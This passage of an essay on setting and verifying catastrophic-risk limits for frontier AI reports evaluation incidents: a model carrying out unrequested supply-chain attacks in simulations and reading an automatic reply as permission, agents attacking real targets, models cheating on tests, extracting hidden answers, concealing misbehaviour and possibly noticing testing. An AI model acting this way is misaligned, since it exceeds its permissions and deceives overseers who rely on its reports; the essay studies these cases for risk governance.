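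The implied tolerance also depends on what the company does when the tests disagree. Suppose the tests err independently and each gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models. A company that stops after any positive result will hold back 27 percent of its safe models. If it stops only after two positive results, it will hold back only 3 percent, but its chance of proceeding with a dangerous model will rise eightfold, from 0.27 to 2.2 percent. Managers tired of false alarms could make that change without rewriting a policy that called for "careful consideration of all test results".

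Proceeding with a dangerous model would not always cause a catastrophe. If 1 in 50 dangerous models caused one, the risk per step would be about 1 in 18,500 with independent test errors and 1 in 1,700 with shared ones. Dividing the UK's upper nuclear limit among developers and steps gave an example limit of 1 in 120,000. The risk under the test rule is about 6 times that limit if errors are independent and about 70 times if they are shared. Five independent tests would meet the limit, but no number of tests would if they always erred together.

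### Should the rules state a number?

Companies have good reasons for leaving the number out. Nobody can directly measure a 1 in 100,000 chance of something that has never happened. A developer required to report a risk below some limit could adjust its assumptions until its estimate met the limit, and outsiders might find that estimate harder to dispute than a test they could repeat. Knowledge of the dangers also changes quickly. Anthropic expects its recommendations to change considerably and hopes to make them more specific over time, which is easier if it hasn't committed to a poorly founded figure.

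Companies might also treat a limit as an allowance. A company whose risk was well below 1 in 10,000 could decide that further safety work was a waste of money, or release sooner and let the risk rise toward the limit. AI regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to keep reducing risk even when it is below the limit, as nuclear operators have to.

Measurement is a more serious problem, but it mainly affects the estimate of a model's risk. A regulator can set a limit of 0.1 percent on total risk before anyone knows whether a given model meets it, just as investigators choose a target toxicity rate before they know how toxic any dose is. If a developer then can't show that its model is within the limit, that is a reason for caution. Without a limit, the same ignorance tends to make it easier to go ahead, because nobody can show that the developer has broken a rule.

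The SaferAI researchers argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of protections, where outsiders can hardly examine it. They add that a stated tolerance lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. Calvin, for example, regards Anthropic's rewrite as abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop, while Anthropic regards it as a response to a problem that no company can solve alone. Neither side can show how much the change matters, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" and a promise that benefits will justify the risk could allow the same amount of risk or very different amounts.

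Adding up risks also requires numbers. If three companies each report that their risk is "low", a regulator can't tell whether the total is 0.03 percent or 3 percent. Even if each company is honest and careful, the public could face more risk than any of them would defend.

On balance, the case for stating a tolerance is stronger than the case against it, as long as someone other than the developer sets it and the developer publishes its assumptions with its estimate. The estimate will often be poor, but a company that claimed a 0.27 percent chance of proceeding with a dangerous model would have to explain why it thought its three tests wouldn't all miss the same danger.

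## How much evidence a per-step limit needs

Suppose a regulator limits the risk of catastrophe to 1 in 120,000 per step, the example figure based on the UK's upper nuclear limit, and a developer takes ten steps without a catastrophe. This record is almost no evidence that the developer kept to the limit, because a developer running a risk of 1 in 100 per step would have the same record nine times out of ten.

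### What a clean result shows

Statisticians express the strength of a clean result as an upper confidence limit. Suppose three patients receive a dose and none has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). If the true DLT rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³, which is 5 percent when p is 63 percent. At any higher rate the chance is below 5 percent, so 63 percent is the 95 percent upper limit. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 63 percent. That claim would require starting from a probability distribution for the rate, as Bayesian designs do.

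If none of six patients has a DLT, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the DLT rate, p, is 39 percent. If one of six does, the limit is 58 percent, the value of p at which the chance of at most one DLT, (1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵, equals 5 percent. The 3+3 rule accepts a dose with one DLT in six patients, so it can accept a dose when the data are still consistent with a DLT rate above one half.

After n trials without an event, the upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When n is large, p is small and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

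| Claim about the event rate | Independent clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in 120,000 | about 360,000 |

Showing that the rate of bad outcomes is below 1 percent takes 299 trials if none occurs and 473 if one does.

Doctors can work with weak evidence because more arrives quickly. At a DLT rate of 25 percent, they see one DLT for every four patients on average, usually within weeks. If a dose looks safer than it is because the first few patients were lucky, the next few will probably reveal the mistake, as happened in the fimepinostat trial. Until then, some patients have a severe but mostly treatable side effect.

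None of this holds for a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 120,000 per step. Three developers who each take two steps a year would need 60,000 years to complete 360,000 steps. Each model also differs from the last, so the steps wouldn't be repetitions of one experiment. And if the catastrophe would kill everyone, people could only ever look back on a record without one, however large the risk was.

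Starting from a prior opinion helps very little. Someone might begin by thinking the per-step risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. After 20 clean steps, they should still give the higher figure a probability of 49.5 percent, because 20 clean steps are very likely at either risk.

A developer can get a large number of trials by testing one model thousands of times. If none of 30,000 test runs fails, the failure rate per run is probably below 1 in 10,000, provided that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Both conditions are hard to meet. If the runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 300 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, there are only 100 independent trials and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent. The unit of the limit also matters, because a model that carries out 10 million tasks a year could meet a limit of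 1 in 10,000 per task and still fail a thousand times a year.

In a note added on September 9 to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It wants readers to consider the clean results together with the remaining failures, the gaps in its monitoring, and its findings on whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

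### Smaller incidents as precursors

Developers can learn more from events that are more common and less serious than a catastrophe. Such an event is a precursor if it could be an early stage of the catastrophe, for example when a model does something dangerous that nobody asked for.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for precursors of this kind in GPT-6 Astra before its public release, using a set-up described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and watched whether it would attack software outside the evaluation. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks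 despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

The 29.2 percent is a rate of attempts in a simulation. Estimating the risk of real harm also requires knowing how often the model would make such attempts outside a simulation, how often the filters and other safeguards would fail to stop them, and how often an attack that got through would do serious damage. AISI considers the first of these the main limitation of its results, because the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

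Some evidence on that point comes from an exercise in which AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks and gave them internet access. Some of the agents began attacking real targets. The software developer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given them access and disabled the model developers' filters. The exercise shows that models sometimes behave this way outside a simulation, but it provides no estimate of how often working safeguards would have stopped them.

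Invented figures show how much the missing links matter. Suppose people give a model 10,000 jobs of this kind a year, it attempts an unrequested attack in 2.9 percent of them (a tenth of the simulated rate), the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 100, and 1 missed attempt in 1,000 causes a disaster. The expected number of disasters is

10,000 × 0.029 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0029

or a risk of about 0.3 percent a year. If each of the last three figures could be ten times higher or lower, the risk lies somewhere between 3 in a million and 95 percent.

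More precursors would narrow the estimates for some of these links, but not for the last one, the chance that a missed attempt ends in disaster. By the rule of three, showing that this chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 missed attempts without a disaster, and no developer should want that many missed attempts.

Precursors are more useful for comparing models. The rate of unrequested attacks rose more than fourfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If the other links had stayed the same, the risk by this route would have risen by the same factor, however large or small it was to begin with. To keep that risk from rising, the developer would have had to make the safeguards fail less than a quarter as often.

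A falling rate is harder to interpret. METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June and found that the model cheated in tests and concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how open the misbehaviour was, because OpenAI had noticed it and would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more if future models were seen to misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A developer that counted only the incidents it noticed could therefore report a falling risk while the risk was rising. AISI adds that its method draws on past incidents, and that spotting kinds of failure not seen in earlier models remains an open problem.

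### Measurements that are too coarse for one step

A limit on the overshoot probability, the chance that the next model exceeds a capability threshold, requires a reasonably fine measure of capability. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which estimates the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it.

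GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in these tests more than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
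| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If each new model doubled the time horizon, that spread would cover more than four steps, so a developer using this measure couldn't tell whether a single step had crossed a threshold.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not at OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. This judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a long-term trend is a poor guide to a step that departs from it.

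AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit to it when asked. Cheating may make a model look more capable than it is, which would make a developer too cautious about its capability. The cheating should also make the developer less confident about the model's behaviour.

A test can also miss a gradual change if it is too easy or too hard. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately leaving a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

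Twelve successes in twelve attempts support a success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a developer who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could not have known whether the next model would succeed in 5 percent of attempts or in all of them, and AISI's own forecast was wrong. Success rates also can't distinguish between models that always succeed, though time and cost still can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

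Even a precise result on Zero Energy would not translate directly into risk. It could overstate the risk because no security staff were watching the network, the models ran without their safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. It could also understate the risk if, as AISI thinks, better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Nobody has measured the size of these effects.

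### Asking experts

When analysts have no observed frequency, they often ask experts for probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts as part of a project led by MIT. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others in between. According to TechTarget, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continued. With better precautions, five of the risks still exceeded 10 percent.

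These figures are much higher than any limit borrowed from nuclear power. Three developers taking two steps a year would take 30 steps in five years, and a 10 percent risk spread over 30 steps is about 0.35 percent per step, or 420 times the example limit of 1 in 120,000. But the survey covered a different kind of catastrophe, counting any outcome that involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. Some single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion. The five risks that stayed above 10 percent included unemployment and environmental harm, which can cause losses that large without being irreversible or tied to a particular new model.

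The answers are also hard to combine into a total. If 18 kinds of catastrophe each had a 10 percent chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent if they were independent, but only 10 percent if they all happened together or not at all. A reader would have to know which of these the experts had in mind, and they may not have considered it.

We can check whether forecasters are well calibrated by collecting many events to which they gave a probability of 10 percent and seeing whether about a tenth of them happened. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day, but the survey's experts will get only one outcome for each kind of risk, after five years. If the 24 catastrophes were independent and had an average probability of 10 percent, there would be an 8 percent chance that none of them happened. So even if none does, the usual 5 percent standard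 would not rule out that average. A Delphi survey brings opinions closer together, but if the experts all rely on the same few studies, their agreement adds little evidence.

When experts disagree, whether a step meets the limit can also depend on how their estimates are combined. Suppose nine experts put the per-step risk at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 10,000 and the mean is about 1 in 100. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the developer passes if it uses the median and fails if it uses the mean, so the regulator should choose the method before anyone sees the estimates.

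### How a number enters a safety case

A safety case, the structured argument that OpenAI now requires for its models, can bring all these kinds of evidence together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who may use it, the objectives define "safe enough", and the arguments connect the objectives to the evidence. In the paper's sketch of a case, the objective is a probability below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Confirming that by observation alone would take 30 million years without such an event.

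The developer instead breaks the objective down into claims that it can support separately. With invented figures, a case for the limit of 1 in 120,000 might look like this:

| Claim | Highest probability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the dangerous ability | 1 in 10 | Capability tests, results from earlier models |
| If so, somebody gets past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | Attacks by outside testers |
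| If so, a catastrophe follows | 1 in 200 | Past incidents, expert estimates |

The product is 1 in 200,000, which meets the limit. The separate figures look much easier to support than the total, but some are still hard. Three hundred failed attacks by outside testers would support a success rate below 1 percent for each attack. But the claim covers everyone who attacks the model during the period. If they make 1,000 serious attempts, the testers would need about 300,000 failed attacks to support it.

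An argument can make up part of the difference. The developer might show that few people have the necessary skill, that it would catch and ban most of them after a failed attempt, or that the dangerous project also needs materials that are hard to obtain. Tests of the model can't supply these facts. The developer still has to turn them into a probability, but reviewers who doubt the result can dispute a specific premise, such as the number of skilled attackers.

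They may also doubt the argument as a whole. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is already over the limit of 1 in 120,000. Adding the risk that remains if the argument is sound brings the total to about 1 in 67,000. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be 99.7 percent sure that its reasoning was free of serious mistakes, and few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence. When the limit is very low, most of the risk may come from the chance that the safety case is wrong. In that case, having outsiders check the argument reduces the stated risk more than another round of tests does.

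A safety case also expires. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. The same rule could define a step for a per-step limit, which would stop a developer from using one approval for a series of upgrades.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers have copied the term "safety case" from industries such as aerospace without adopting enough of the method. In their view, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before development and continue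 until the system is retired.

The rule of three supports their objection. A safety case that depends on tests of the finished model has all the weaknesses of a clean record, while evidence about how the developer built the model doesn't depend on counting failures. METR, for instance, gave OpenAI credit for avoiding training against the model's written reasoning, since a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to hide its intentions. Nobody has a good way to put a number on how much such a decision lowers the risk.

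Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the broader criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. They find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in established industries, though most practitioners believe they do.

### Are these numbers too soft to govern by?

Some critics think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no place in policy. An essay in Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of discussions about "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Its authors have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they distrust precise-looking figures that depend on speculative chains of events. They cite a RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a means because there are too few working warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly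 produce enough powerful greenhouse gas. They ask why an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. They also point out that the alarming incidents of 2026 happened in tests that pushed models to their limits, often with safeguards off, much as test pilots push a prototype aircraft.

The criticism of the chains is fair, and it also applies to the invented example, whose range runs from 3 in a million to 95 percent. But an official who approves a model because the danger seems "remote" has also judged how likely each link is, or has skipped some of them. That judgement is as uncertain as a numerical estimate, and critics can't point to the link they think is wrong.

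This reply shows only that unstated judgements are no firmer, not that stating a number leads to better decisions. People may defer to a figure of 1 in 200,000 more than they should, especially if they never see the assumptions behind it. The figure also leaves out every route to disaster that nobody has thought of. A regulator can reduce undue deference by requiring a range and a description of each link, but the unforeseen routes remain a problem whether or not anyone uses numbers.

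The essay's objection applies most strongly to a single probability of doom from all causes. The essay accepts that AI could contribute to catastrophes short of extinction, and it calls for examining the actual pathways. An estimate for one specified pathway, with its links set out, comes close to this.

Regulators can also use a risk limit only to help set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, which keeps uncertain risk estimates out of the final decision. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. An inspector can then check whether the measures are in place without recalculating the risk. But the judgment that those measures keep the risk within the limit still depends on the estimate, so someone has to review it when new evidence arrives.

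### Using a limit that nobody can verify

A few events can refute a claim that would take thousands of clean trials to confirm. Suppose a safety case for the 1 in 120,000 limit assumes that a model escapes its test environment in at most 1 percent of steps, and two models escape in the first ten steps. If the assumption were true, the chance of two or more escapes would be at most 0.4 percent. The developer should then withdraw the safety case, even though both escapes were harmless and the risk of catastrophe still hasn't been measured.

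A limit also sets what the developer has to prove. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Without a stated limit, the developer doesn't know what that argument has to establish, and may find out only after testing, when it is tempting to settle for whatever the tests happened to show. Stating the limit first lets the developer work out in advance how many tests each claim requires. If a claim requires 300,000 tests and there is money for 300, the developer knows before starting that it needs another kind of evidence or a stronger safeguard.

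The regulator has to say what kind of argument it will accept. If it accepted only observed frequencies at 95 percent confidence, a limit of 1 in 120,000 would amount to a ban on new models. The limit would have no effect, though, if any estimate below it were enough. The regulator could instead require outside reviewers to agree on the safety case's weakest premise, then check whether the case still holds when that premise is ten times worse. The invented safety case, with its estimate of 1 in 200,000, would fail this check.

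Regulators and developers can also agree beforehand which results will stop the next step, as the fimepinostat investigators did when they fixed the number of DLTs that would lead to a safety review. Even if the risk per step were 1 percent, as assumed, the chance of one escape in ten steps would be nearly 10 percent, so a single escape wouldn't refute the safety case. It could still be enough to delay the eleventh step until someone found out how the model escaped.
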